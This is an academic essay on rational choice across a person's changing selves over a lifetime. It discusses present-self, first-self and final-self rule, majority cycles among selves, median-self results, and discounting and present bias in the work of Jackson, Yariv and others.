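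One of Hedden's arguments involves a machine that scans and destroys a woman in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But we can work out what the Los Angeles copy should believe from her present evidence alone. So Hedden concludes that what rationality requires shouldn't depend on who is the same person as whom. He also argues that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental state.

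The paper covers only belief. If the same view holds for preferences, someone who leaves a city career for a farm at 50 needn't be irrational, even if the move wastes decades of the younger self's work. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni appeals to Hedden to support his doubts that rationality requires consistent choices over time.

A review of Hedden's *Reasons without Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises the objection that pursuing a goal takes time. Someone who wants a degree has to choose a subject and keep studying it. Hedden could reply that the student may have good reason to continue on each day, especially as graduation gets closer. But Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that some norms govern processes rather than moments, and that Hedden's arguments don't undermine them. If choosing a life is a process of this kind, a person could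 violate such a norm over twenty years without being irrational at any moment.

Even if Hedden is right, his view gives the present self less authority than it may seem to. Under Impartiality, the 30-year-old can treat the 70-year-old's wishes like a neighbor's, which people often have moral reasons to respect. His view also doesn't show that one self may decide for another, as Fernando does if he signs the pension form.

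Pettigrew calls present-self rule a "tyranny of the current self" because it lets people escape their current values only when doing so serves those values. It would let Giang become less serious because he already wants to be. But Aneri would have to choose conservation work because she currently prefers it, however much she would come to value police work if she joined the police.

Rule by the present self is a milder tyranny because the selves take turns, but earlier selves have much more power than later ones. A person can choose a profession, have children or ruin their health at 20, and can't reverse any of this at 70. If the first self could make binding choices about everything, present-self rule would amount to first-self rule.

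### Commitment and the first self

Mitrouchev and Buonomo call first-self rule the "priority rule". They think it is plausible only if the first self makes a contract with its future selves and takes full responsibility for the consequences. But the 70-year-old self can't agree to a contract when the person is 30. The running example also starts at 30, although a person's first self is a child. If the rule applied from childhood, the boy in Hare's example who wants to be a train driver would have to spend his life on the railways.

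The best argument for letting an earlier self rule is that people need to be able to commit themselves. In the social media example, Pettigrew could install an app at 12:59 that logs him off after five minutes. He would then get the outcome he most wants, minus the cost of the app. This seems sensible, but partly because his original preference returns by 1:31, so the selves before and after the temptation agree and overrule a self that lasts half an hour. In the running example, the 30-year-old's preference for the city over the farm returns at 70, but their preference for the city over travel never does.

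Pettigrew also points out that many philosophers think removing an option reduces a person's autonomy, particularly if the person would have chosen it. The app reduces the later self's autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self, but if it belongs to the whole person, they may still be directing their own life. Losing half an hour online seems minor on either view, but a 30-year-old who permanently rules out travel may be binding selves who will exist for decades. Pettigrew raises a similar worry about the view that people should always carry out the plan they first judged best. On that view, someone who had planned their whole life could never act on new preferences, and he doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

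Advance directives, or living wills, provide a more serious case for letting an earlier self rule. In them, people state how others should treat them if they later lose the ability to decide. Someone might refuse resuscitation, or a vegetarian might ask carers not to serve them meat even if they request it. Without such directives, people who expect to develop dementia would have no way to protect commitments that have shaped their lives.

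But this doesn't support following the *first* self, because someone who writes one directive at 50 and another at 65 will normally expect the second to replace the first. Authority seems to belong to the latest self that can still understand the decision.

Pettigrew questions whether even that self should prevail. Advanced dementia may make someone's beliefs about the consequences of their choices less reliable, but he finds it less plausible that it makes their desires less legitimate. He has spent twenty years helping to run a club for adults with cognitive and learning disabilities, where carers help people achieve their aims but aren't tempted to replace those aims. With dementia, others can compare the person with their earlier selves, and this tempts them to see the person as diminished. Pettigrew suggests that a former lawyer who now loves coloring and dancing may simply be paying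 better attention to real pleasures, though they might seem to have settled for less.

On this view, carers should help the vegetarian understand what is on the plate, but should be reluctant to refuse a request for meat. But the distinction between beliefs and desires can be hard to apply. If the vegetarian has forgotten how people treat farm animals, their request may reflect a lost belief rather than a new value. In that case, carers can still learn from the directive what the person would want if they remembered.

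### Hindsight and the last self

The final self remembers much of what the earlier ones had to imagine. But if earlier selves could predict that knowledge, they could use it without adopting the final self's tastes. The final self has also experienced only one life, so a 70-year-old who has always worked in a city may know no more about farming than they did at 30.

The choice itself may also produce their approval. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push him into adopting a child, which he strongly opposes. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging people toward better choices, proposed judging a nudge by whether the people it influences approve of it. The government's nudge passes this test but still seems incompatible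 with his autonomy. If he remains grateful until he dies, final-self rule also supports the government's choice.

Other final selves care too little about what came before. Pettigrew's Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While writing it, she would strongly want to have finished a book, but she knows writers tend to lose this desire once they finish. If her final self would rather have had the free time, then under final-self rule she should not start. Pettigrew thinks writing the novel is rational, since she would spend those years working toward something she values.

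The person may not know which self will be the last, either. If they die at 60 in the running example, the 50-year-old is the last self and the rule recommends the farm instead of travel.

On a deathbed, the present self and the final self are the same, so both rules follow whatever the dying person wants. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified of dying and wants a priest. Many people think Bill shouldn't call one. Pettigrew explains this by saying that Bill's values haven't changed, and fear is interfering with his ability to act on them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who finds God after seeing Michelangelo's *Pietà* in the Vatican and is then fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. It seems fine for Brenda to call a priest, because her values have changed. But final-self rule would also let a few days of belief determine how good her decades as an atheist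 were, and her case doesn't support that.

Kahneman asked which self should have authority because he had found that patients judged painful experiences differently during and after them. In a passage that Mitrouchev and Buonomo quote, Sunstein extends the question to temptation. Giving in might be one of the best experiences of someone's life, even if they would have refused beforehand and regret it afterwards. He asks why their view before or after should count for more than their view during the experience. This makes the app harder to defend, because agreement between the earlier and later selves doesn't show that the self in between is wrong.

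Sunstein answers that we need an external standard for what makes the person's life better, all things considered. Mitrouchev and Buonomo agree that the present and priority rules seem arbitrary without one. But if we had such a standard, we could use it to choose the life directly and wouldn't need to put any self in charge.

### An endless line of generations

Economists studying choices that affect many generations have found a more formal reason to expect rule by the first voter. They consider an infinite sequence of generations, each living for one period, and compare streams that list what happens in each period. With infinitely many voters, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, but they rely on decisive groups that nobody can define explicitly.

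In *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, Ferejohn and Page (1978) added a condition about time, called stationarity. If two streams have the same first period, removing it from both and moving every later period up by one doesn't change how they rank. Formally, if x₁ = y₁, then (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) ranks at least as high as (y₁, y₂, y₃, …) exactly when (x₂, x₃, …) ranks at least as high as (y₂, y₃, …). Bossert and Suzumura (2010) explain in *Multi-Profile Intergenerational Social Choice* that any rule that meets stationarity and all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators must make the first generation a dictator.

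Ferejohn and Page left open whether any such rule exists, and in 1980 Edward Packel proved that none does. No rule that always gives a complete ranking can accept every profile and satisfy both weak Pareto and stationarity, even if independence and transitivity are not required. Bossert and Suzumura show that the impossibility holds even if the ranking can be incomplete.

Their proof works equally well for a person with infinitely many yearly selves. Suppose the selves in odd years prefer to spend their own year at home, and the selves in even years prefer to spend theirs abroad. The first self also cares about the third year, but only to break ties, and wants to be at home then too. Consider three schedules, which keep alternating after the fourth year:

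| Schedule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Abroad | Home | Abroad | Home |
| Q | Home | Abroad | Home | Abroad |
| R | Abroad | Abroad | Home | Abroad |

Every self prefers R to P, so weak Pareto requires R to rank above P. R and P have the same first year, and removing it turns R into P and P into Q, so stationarity requires P to rank above Q. But every self prefers Q to P, so weak Pareto requires Q to rank above P.

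The contradiction arises because stationarity moves the schedules forward by a year while leaving the selves where they are. Bossert and Suzumura find this counterintuitive, since the first generation's preferences still count after its period is gone. They propose removing those preferences along with the period. They also assume that each generation cares only about its own period.

With these changes, only one rule satisfies weak Pareto, Pareto indifference, independence and the new version of stationarity. Bossert and Suzumura call it a chronological dictatorship. The first generation decides unless it is indifferent, in which case the second decides, and so on. This rule is harsh on later selves. Suppose each self in the running example applies its ranking only to its own stage of life. The plan city, city, farm gives the 30-year-old their favorite and the other two selves their least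 favorite. The plan farm, farm, travel gives the 30-year-old their second choice and the other two their favorites. A chronological dictatorship selects the first plan because the 30-year-old prefers it.

The first generation has this power because we can remove periods only from the front. Suppose the second in line were always the dictator. If two streams had the same first period, the second generation would decide between them. But once we removed that period and the first generation, the third generation would be second in line and might decide the other way. This problem doesn't arise if the first in line is the dictator, because the first generation is indifferent between streams that give it the same thing, so the second generation decides both before and after the removal.

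These results apply only partly to a finite life. The proof with schedules P, Q and R works only if the schedules go on forever, because removing a year from a finite life makes it shorter. The chronological result also assumes that selves care only about their own years, whereas in the voting model they can rank whole lives.

A finite life also has a last self, so we could let the 70-year-old decide, with the 50-year-old breaking ties and the 30-year-old breaking any that remain. If two plans treat the 30-year-old's years the same way, we can remove those years and that self, and the 70-year-old still decides. This rule therefore satisfies the finite version of Bossert and Suzumura's stationarity condition, so within a finite life the condition doesn't favor the first self over the last.

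## Majority rule, cycles and gradual drift

If neither the first self nor the last should rule alone, the obvious alternative is to give every self one vote. For a choice between two options, there is a good argument for this. As List explains, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

1. It gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
2. It doesn't matter who casts which vote.
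3. If every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
4. If voters move toward an option, the result never moves away from it, and one such move is enough to break a tie.

One could object that within a life it matters who casts which vote, since some selves last longer or know more than others. One could also object to treating both options alike, because a person is usually already living one of them. Someone might reasonably refuse to leave a career unless two-thirds of their selves favor leaving, much as courts presume a defendant innocent.

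With three or more options, majority rule has a worse problem.

### Going round in a circle

In the running example, the rankings are city, farm, travel at 30, farm, travel, city at 50, and travel, city, farm at 70. If the selves vote on two lives at a time, the results are:

| Vote | For the first option | For the second option | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| City or farm | 30, 70 | 50 | City |
| Farm or travel | 30, 50 | 70 | Farm |
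| Travel or city | 50, 70 | 30 | Travel |

The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each self's ranking is transitive. Whichever life the person picks, two of their three selves would prefer the same alternative. If the person paid a small fee for each switch the majority wanted, they could pay to go from the city to travel, then to the farm, and then back to the city.

Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, point out that the paradox can also arise when one person combines the attributes of risky options, and they conclude that intransitive, or cyclical, choices can be justified. Even if they are right, a majority cycle doesn't help someone decide how to live.

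Committees often get around this by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third. In a cycle, the option left until last always wins, so whichever self sets the order can decide the result. The 30-year-old would leave the city until last, the 50-year-old the farm, and the 70-year-old travel. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2012) say that one reason to want a group's preferences to be transitive is that this protects against such manipulation.

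Within a life, the present self seems to set the order of the votes, because no other self is there to object. But if the 30-year-old is only imagining a vote, they can see that a different order would change the result, so they have little reason to trust any of the results.

Real decisions are different because options expire at different times. Suppose the person has to accept a city job at 30 or lose it, but can choose between the farm and travel later. If they turn the job down, the majority will later choose the farm over travel, so the decision at 30 is between the city and the farm, and the city wins. If a farm comes up for sale first, turning it down leads to travel, and the farm beats travel. If travel has to start first, turning it down leads to the city, and travel beats the city.

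So if the selves look ahead, the option that expires first wins. Training requirements, property prices and health determine much of the order in which options expire, so nobody has to choose it. When a cycle exists, majority rule will therefore tend to favor lives that people have to begin young.

### Cycles and gradual change

Cycles may be fairly unusual, however. With three selves and three options, only 12 of the 216 profiles without ties produce one, or about 6%. List notes that this proportion rises with the number of voters and options, but cycles can be much less likely if some profiles are even slightly more common than others.

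A person's neighboring selves usually have similar preferences, and this can make a difference. In the running example, the city falls from first place to last between 30 and 50. Suppose we add selves at 40 and 60, so that only two neighboring options change places at each step:

| Age | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | City | Farm | Travel |
| 40 | Farm | City | Travel |
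| 50 | Farm | Travel | City |
| 60 | Travel | Farm | City |
| 70 | Travel | City | Farm |

The farm now beats both the city and travel by three votes to two, so the cycle is gone. But it returns if each ranking gets one vote for every year it lasts and the transitional stages are short enough. If the rankings at 30, 50 and 70 last twelve years each and the two transitional rankings last four years each, the city beats the farm by 24 to 20, while the farm still beats travel and travel still beats the city. Gradual change therefore makes this cycle less likely but doesn't rule it out.

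### The median self

Majority cycles can't occur if preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options lie on one line and each self likes an option less the further it is from that self's ideal on either side. The Scottish economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's ideal then beats every other option if the number of voters is odd.

To prove this, let m be the middle ideal when we list the selves' ideals from lowest to highest, and take any option x below m. The middle self prefers m to x. So does every self whose ideal is above m, because x is further below that ideal than m is. Together these selves form a majority, so m beats x. The same reasoning works for any option above m.

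There can't be a cycle among the other options either. For any three options, if no self is indifferent between any two of them, the selves' preferences among the three are still single-peaked. One of the three therefore beats the other two, which can't happen in a cycle.

To apply this to one life, suppose someone at 30 is choosing a profession, and each profession has standard weekly hours that they can't change later. Each self has a view about how many hours the person should work throughout their career, and the ideals fall with age:

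| Age | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weekly hours | 55 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

The median is 40 hours, the ideal of the self at age 50. It beats 45 hours with the votes of the selves at 50, 60 and 70, and it beats 35 hours with the votes of the selves at 30, 40 and 50. The example uses the selves' true ideals, so it sets aside whether the present self could gain by misreporting them.

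The average of the five ideals is 36. If the 70-year-old wanted no work at all, the average would fall to 34 but the median would stay at 40. Finding the median requires only the order of the ideals, which is an advantage if we can't put the selves' preferences on a common scale.

### Does middle age always win?

If a person's ideals move in one direction throughout life, the selves fall in the same order by ideal as by age, or in the reverse order. If the selves are also evenly spaced in age, the middle-aged self has the median ideal, however fast the person changes.

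| Pattern of change | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | Winning hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 55 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 40 |
| Mostly early | 55 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| Mostly late | 55 | 54 | 53 | 12 | 10 | 53 |

The pattern affects what the 50-year-old wants, but the 50-year-old gets that outcome every time, even with one self per year from 30 to 70.

If each self ranks options only by their distance from its ideal, the majority agrees with the 50-year-old about every pair of options. When the 50-year-old prefers the lower of two figures, so do the selves with lower ideals, and together they are a majority. The same is true for the higher figure and the selves with higher ideals. So if we consider only lives that drift steadily, the 50-year-old is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

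But the 50-year-old has this power only while their ideal is between the others'. If the 50-year-old wanted to work 60 hours, the median would be 50, which is the 40-year-old's ideal. If the 70-year-old missed working and wanted 45 hours, the 70-year-old would win. The 50-year-old is more like Zelig, the committee member who was always in the majority, than like an ordinary dictator, who doesn't have to hold moderate views to prevail.

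In one sense, 40 hours is also the best compromise. Its distances from the five ideals add up to 70 hours, the smallest possible total, compared with 74 for the average of 36. The median therefore gives the highest total utility if every self loses the same amount for each hour of difference. The average does if losses grow with the square of the distance.

Some selves may also care more than others. List describes a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, in a vote between two options, total utility is highest when each voter's weight is proportional to their stake. A voter's stake is the difference in utility between the options for that voter. In a vote between 40 and 25 hours, the three younger selves prefer 40. If the two older selves each have twice as much at stake as each younger self, 25 hours wins by four to three. Measuring stakes requires a common scale, though, and one of the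 median's main advantages is that it doesn't need one.

The result also depends on which selves vote. If past selves don't, only the selves at 50, 60 and 70 remain when the person reaches 50. Their median is the 60-year-old's ideal of 25 hours, so the 50-year-old, whose ideal decided the original vote, would now lose. With one self per year and a life that ends at 70, the winner is always the self halfway between the person's present age and 70, so the person may keep wanting to revise the decision. Counting past selves avoids this, but then a person at 69 has to give as much weight to what they wanted at 31 as to what they want now.

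### When a conversion reorders the options

A sudden change doesn't have to produce a cycle. Suppose someone wants to work 55 hours until a conversion at age 45, and only 10 hours afterwards. The preferences are still single-peaked, and 10 hours wins because the selves at 50, 60 and 70 outvote the two earlier ones. If the conversion happens at age 55 instead, 55 hours wins. Every self wants either 10 or 55 hours, so the median is one of those two, and the date of the conversion determines which.

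Black's theorem fails if a conversion changes the order of the options themselves. Suppose the person can work 60 hours, 30 hours or not at all:

| Age | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 hours | 30 hours | No work |
| 50 | 30 hours | No work | 60 hours |
| 70 | No work | 60 hours | 30 hours |

By 70, the person has come to believe that work is either a calling that deserves complete devotion or a distraction from prayer, so working half-time seems worse to them than either extreme. A majority of the selves prefers 60 hours to 30, 30 to no work, and no work to 60.

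No arrangement of the three options on a line makes every self's preferences single-peaked. A self with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle option last, but here each option is last for one of the selves. The same is true of the city, the farm and travel.

List mentions the hypothesis that discussion can make a group's preferences single-peaked by focusing its members on a shared dimension, and says evidence from deliberative opinion polls is consistent with it. A person's successive selves can't hold such a discussion, so they may focus on different dimensions. For example, someone might think at 30 that a choice is about working hours and at 70 that it is about God.

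### Drift in two dimensions

Values can also change in more than one respect at once. Jackson and Yariv cite work by Charles Plott in 1967 and Richard McKelvey in the 1970s showing that majority voting over options with several dimensions leads to cycles if preferences are diverse enough.

For example, suppose a plan for a life sets an amount of work and an amount of travel, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The self at 30 wants 8 units of work and 4 of travel, the self at 50 wants 4 and 8, and the self at 70 wants 0 and 4. The person's interest in work falls steadily, while their interest in travel rises and then falls. Each self prefers plans that are closer to its ideal on a graph of work against travel.

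| Plan | Work | Travel | Distance from ideal at 30 | Distance at 50 | Distance at 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

B beats A because the selves at 30 and 50 prefer it. C then beats B with the votes of the selves at 30 and 70, and D beats C with the votes of the selves at 50 and 70. Three majority votes have taken the person from A, a reasonable compromise, to D, a plan that all three selves think is worse.

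The same problem arises from any starting plan. The three ideals form a triangle on the graph. If a plan is off the straight line through two of the ideals, moving it directly toward that line brings it closer to both ideals. No point lies on all three lines, so two selves can always agree on an improvement.

The curved path of the ideals matters here. If the ideals moved along a straight line and each self judged plans only by their distance from its own ideal, the middle self's ideal would beat every other plan.

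The person could instead take the median for work and the median for travel separately. Both are 4, which gives plan A. But the result depends on how they describe the options, even when no self's preferences change. Suppose they decide how much work and travel to do in total, and how much more to work than travel. The selves' ideal totals are 12, 12 and 4, and their ideal differences are 4, −4 and −4. The medians are 12 and −4, which means 4 units of work and 8 of travel, the plan the 50-year-old wants.

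Even in the working-hours example, the choice has five dimensions instead of one if the person can set different hours for each decade, so the median result no longer applies. Jackson and Yariv find a related problem when people with different discount factors vote on how to spread consumption over time.

### Cycles in the laboratory

A person can produce a majority cycle without being confused about what they want. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. She always chooses the closer place, but she teaches on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, each day in a different building. Her rankings on those three days have the same pattern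 as the running example.

Regenwetter and Popova (2011), in *Consensus with oneself*, studied this idea in the laboratory. They examined how much each person's choices varied when the same pairs of options came up repeatedly, and searched for majority cycles and for disagreements between majority rule and the Borda count. They note that such choices often change dramatically within very short periods. Researchers often treat the option a person chooses most often as the one they truly prefer, which amounts to a majority vote among that person's selves at different moments. Regenwetter and Popova warn that this can create cycles, and that testing for them is statistically difficult.

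An earlier experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky shows why. In 1969 he selected eight students from 18 because they seemed prone to intransitive choices, and offered them each pair from a set of five gambles 20 times. He counted a student as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more often, and reported that some of these preferences formed cycles. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a 1985 reanalysis found that only one of these violations of transitivity was statistically significant.

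Regenwetter and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with 18 students who had not been through any selection. Each made 818 choices, including practice rounds and distractors, and chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. The question was whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of transitive rankings, with a possibly different ranking each time. If they do, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z must satisfy:

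P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

So someone who picks x over y 90% of the time, and y over z 90% of the time, must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The adviser's choices only just satisfy the condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the most it allows. Of the 54 sets of results, one for each student and set of gambles, only two violated such conditions significantly, and both came from the same student.

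This suggests that people's rankings are usually transitive at any given moment. We can't infer from it how often those rankings produce majority cycles, because the adviser's choices would pass the same test. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, also found little sign of lasting intransitivity, since few people repeated an intransitive pattern when given the same choices again.

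The voting model would also require changes in people's choices to reflect changes in their preferences. Birnbaum contrasts this interpretation with one in which people have stable preferences within each block of trials but make random errors. On that view, a majority vote filters out mistakes. If each choice has an independent 80% chance of matching what the person prefers, the majority of five choices will match it about 94% of the time. But the 30-year-old who wants a city career isn't making a mistake about what the 70-year-old wants, so counting their votes can't serve the same purpose.

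Random variation is also more likely in choices between these gambles than in choices between lives. In one of the three sets, every gamble had the same expected value of $8.80, so a student could easily prefer one now and another a few minutes later. When people are close to indifferent, small samples can show majority cycles by chance. Someone who loves their city career at 30 and their farm at 50 may feel strongly both times and never waver within either period. To find out how often such people have majority cycles, researchers would need to ask them to rank the same lives several years apart and check that their answers were stable from week to week.

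## Selves who discount the future differently

So far, the selves have wanted different lives, but selves who want the same things can still disagree about when to have them. One might spend a windfall at once and another save it, although both would enjoy the money equally. Economists represent this difference with a discount factor, δ, which multiplies the value of a benefit once for each period of delay. If a stream of consumption gives utility u(c₀) now, u(c₁) next period, and so on, its value is:

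U = u(c₀) + δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …

Under exponential discounting, every extra period of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion. So an exponential discounter who prefers $10 today to $15 tomorrow also prefers $10 in 100 days to $15 in 101 days.

An average of exponential discounters doesn't have this property. Suppose we give equal weight to two evaluators, who could be selves or just competing motives, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. They value a benefit of 1 as follows:

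| Evaluator | Now | In 1 period | In 2 periods | In 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Patient | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.427 |

On average, the selves value 10 now more than 14 next period, by 10 to 9.8, but they value 14 in two periods more than 10 in one, by 7.42 to 7. A person who follows the average therefore plans to wait for the 14. If they average again with equal weights once the 10 is available, they take it instead.

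The impatient evaluator prefers the 10 in both choices, and the patient one prefers the 14. But delaying both benefits by a period halves the strength of the impatient evaluator's preference, from 3 to 1.5, while the patient one's falls only from 2.6 to 2.34. The patient evaluator therefore wins only when both benefits are in the future.

Economists call this pattern present bias. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum of utilities is present-biased if it gives positive weight to evaluators with different discount factors, provided the evaluators all get the same utility as one another from each period's consumption. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of impulsive choice.

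Real people show the same pattern. In an experiment by Ainslie and Haslam that Jackson and Yariv cite, most people preferred a $100 check today to a $200 check in two years, but preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. A person could make these choices by averaging several motives or by having a single motive and discounting hyperbolically, so we can't conclude from such reversals that a person contains several evaluators.

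### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Some other way of combining the evaluators might avoid the reversal. Jackson and Yariv show that none does under these assumptions:

1. Each evaluator discounts exponentially, with a factor between 0 and 1, and its utility rises smoothly with consumption.
2. All the evaluators judge the same stream from the same date.
3. The combined utility function is smooth and respects unanimity, so if every evaluator prefers one stream to another, it does too.
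4. Adding the same first period to two streams, and moving everything else back by one, never changes their combined ranking. Nor does changing what happens in periods where the two streams are the same.

If the evaluators all have different discount factors, the combined function must match one evaluator's. This is a weaker kind of dictatorship than Arrow's, because which evaluator it matches may vary from one profile to another.

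The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a combined function meeting the fourth condition must itself discount exponentially, with a single factor. The next step is to show that this factor must belong to one of the evaluators. Suppose instead that we use 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. Consider a change to the person's plans that adds 96 units of utility now, takes away 280 next period and adds 200 the period after:

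| Discount factor | Value of the change |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 − 140 + 50 = 6 |
| 0.9 | 96 − 252 + 162 = 6 |
| 0.7 | 96 − 196 + 98 = −2 |

Both evaluators want the change, but it lowers the value of the combined function. The impatient evaluator likes the early gain, and the patient one doesn't mind waiting for the late gain. An evaluator in between gives the middle period too much weight for either gain to justify the change. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a change whenever the combined discount factor differs from all the evaluators' factors. The proof ends with a similar argument that the combined function must also share the utility function of the evaluator whose factor it uses.

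If we average the two evaluators' utilities instead of their discount factors, the change is worth 96 − 196 + 106 = 6, so the combined function accepts it and respects unanimity. But this function uses the same weights that produced the reversal between 10 and 14, so its choices are inconsistent. Averaging the discount factors keeps choices consistent but can violate unanimity.

The conflict arises only when there are at least three periods. With only two periods, or when each option is a single reward on a known date, we can use the average discount factor without overruling a unanimous preference. The conflict also disappears if all the evaluators have the same discount factor, since we can then average their utilities period by period.

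### Planners in the laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) studied whether people who choose on behalf of others show present bias. In the 2011 version of the study, 60 participants acted as planners for groups of three. Each planner made 38 choices between two options for the group's consumption over three periods. The experimenters assigned the group members discount factors and showed the planner what each option was worth to each member. Planners' choices affected only other people's earnings.

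In one pair of choices, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever the planner chose:

| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 next period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 next period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 in two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximizes the total picks 105 in the first choice and 160 in the second, as more than a third of the participants did. Across all the choices designed to test consistency, Jackson and Yariv classified 75% of the planners as present-biased and only one as consistent. Just under a third of the planners seemed to care only about the total, while the rest also disliked inequality.

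The experiment shows that people who weigh conflicting claims sensibly can form the rankings that lead to reversals. It doesn't show that the planners would have abandoned a plan of their own, because they never had to wait for anything. I'm less sure how far the result extends to one person's successive selves, since inequality between strangers may matter more than inequality between parts of a life.

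### Voting on streams

Jackson and Yariv prove that majority rule over streams of consumption produces cycles whenever there are at least three evaluators, they get the same utility from each period's consumption, and no majority shares a discount factor. The proof assumes that any stream is possible. Under these conditions, the evaluator with the median discount factor won't always win a majority vote as the median self did with working hours, even though discount factors also lie on a line.

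Their own example uses factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, but less extreme factors also work. Suppose plan A is steady, plan B is the change from the proof, and plan C is a milder version of it:

| Plan | Utility compared with A: now, next period, period after | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +96, −280, +200 | 6 | −2 | 6 |
| C | +62, −160, +100 | 7 | −1 | −1 |

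B beats A with the votes of the least and most patient evaluators, C beats B with those of the two less patient ones, and A beats C with those of the two more patient ones. The evaluators can be ordered by patience, but the plans have no matching order because a plan can be better in one period and worse in another. Jackson and Yariv explain that impatient evaluators care most about consumption now, patient ones about total consumption, and moderate ones about how the plan spreads it over time.

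### Judging a life from different dates

These results apply most directly to motives a person has at the same time. Jackson and Yariv distinguish their setting from conflicts between current and future selves. Successive selves judge a life from different dates and may not care about periods that are already over.

This matters even if the selves have the same discount factor. Suppose a life has three stages, and the selves at the first two both have a factor of 0.5 per stage. The second self gives no weight to the past.

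| Self | Weight on stage 1 | Weight on stage 2 | Weight on stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The average ranks a benefit of 8 in stage 2 above a benefit of 10 in stage 1, by 6 to 5. If we move both benefits one stage later, the 10 ranks higher, by 7.5 to 3. So the combined ranking violates the fourth assumption of the theorem, although the selves are equally patient. The person is more willing to wait in the first choice than in the second, so this isn't present bias. They also have no reason to abandon their plans, because both selves think stage 2 matters twice as much as stage 3.

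The theorem applies to successive selves only if each self ranks the whole life, including the past, with a formula that discounts from the beginning of that life. A 70-year-old with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 would then care roughly 68 times as much about the year they were 30 as about the present year, which hardly anyone does.

The theorem fits more naturally if someone at 30 who expects to become more patient gives weight to that future patience now, while still measuring every delay from age 30. The example with factors of 0.5 and 0.9 works this way. But the later self then contributes only its patience, not its view of the life from age 70.

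Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's notion of consistency runs together separate properties:

- **Time consistency:** if a plan is best now, the rest of it is still best when its later steps fall due.
- **Time invariance:** the person ranks future streams the same way at every date, counting delays from the present.
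- **Stationarity:** as in Ferejohn and Page's result, a first period that two streams share doesn't affect how they rank at any one date.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, as the economist Yoram Halevy observed. Jackson and Yariv's condition combines stationarity with time invariance. Millner and Heal accept that a combined ranking can't be stationary if it gives weight to evaluators with different discount factors. But it can still be time consistent if we give up time invariance.

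In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Zuber finds that a rule that respects unanimity can produce a combined ranking that is time consistent and independent of history only if the individuals' utilities are additive and the combined function is a weighted sum of them. For the combined ranking also to be stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Additivity is a demanding condition for a life, because it means that what happens in one year can't affect how much another is worth. The preferences of a 70-year-old who values retirement more because they worked hard for forty years violate it. But Jackson and Yariv note that Zuber lets each individual have a separate stream of consumption, and successive selves share one life, so his result doesn't directly apply to them.

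### Letting the weights change

To keep the combined ranking consistent, Millner and Heal multiply each evaluator's weight by its discount factor as each period passes, and then rescale the weights to sum to 1. If wᵢ is evaluator i's initial weight, its weight after τ periods is:

wᵢ(τ) = wᵢδᵢ^τ / (w₁δ₁^τ + … + wₙδₙ^τ)

With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal weights at the start, the impatient evaluator's share falls to 36% after one period, 24% after two and 0.3% after ten. This shift removes the reversal. When the person can take the 10, waiting one more period for the 14 has a combined value of 14 × (0.357 × 0.5 + 0.643 × 0.9), or about 10.6, so they wait as planned.

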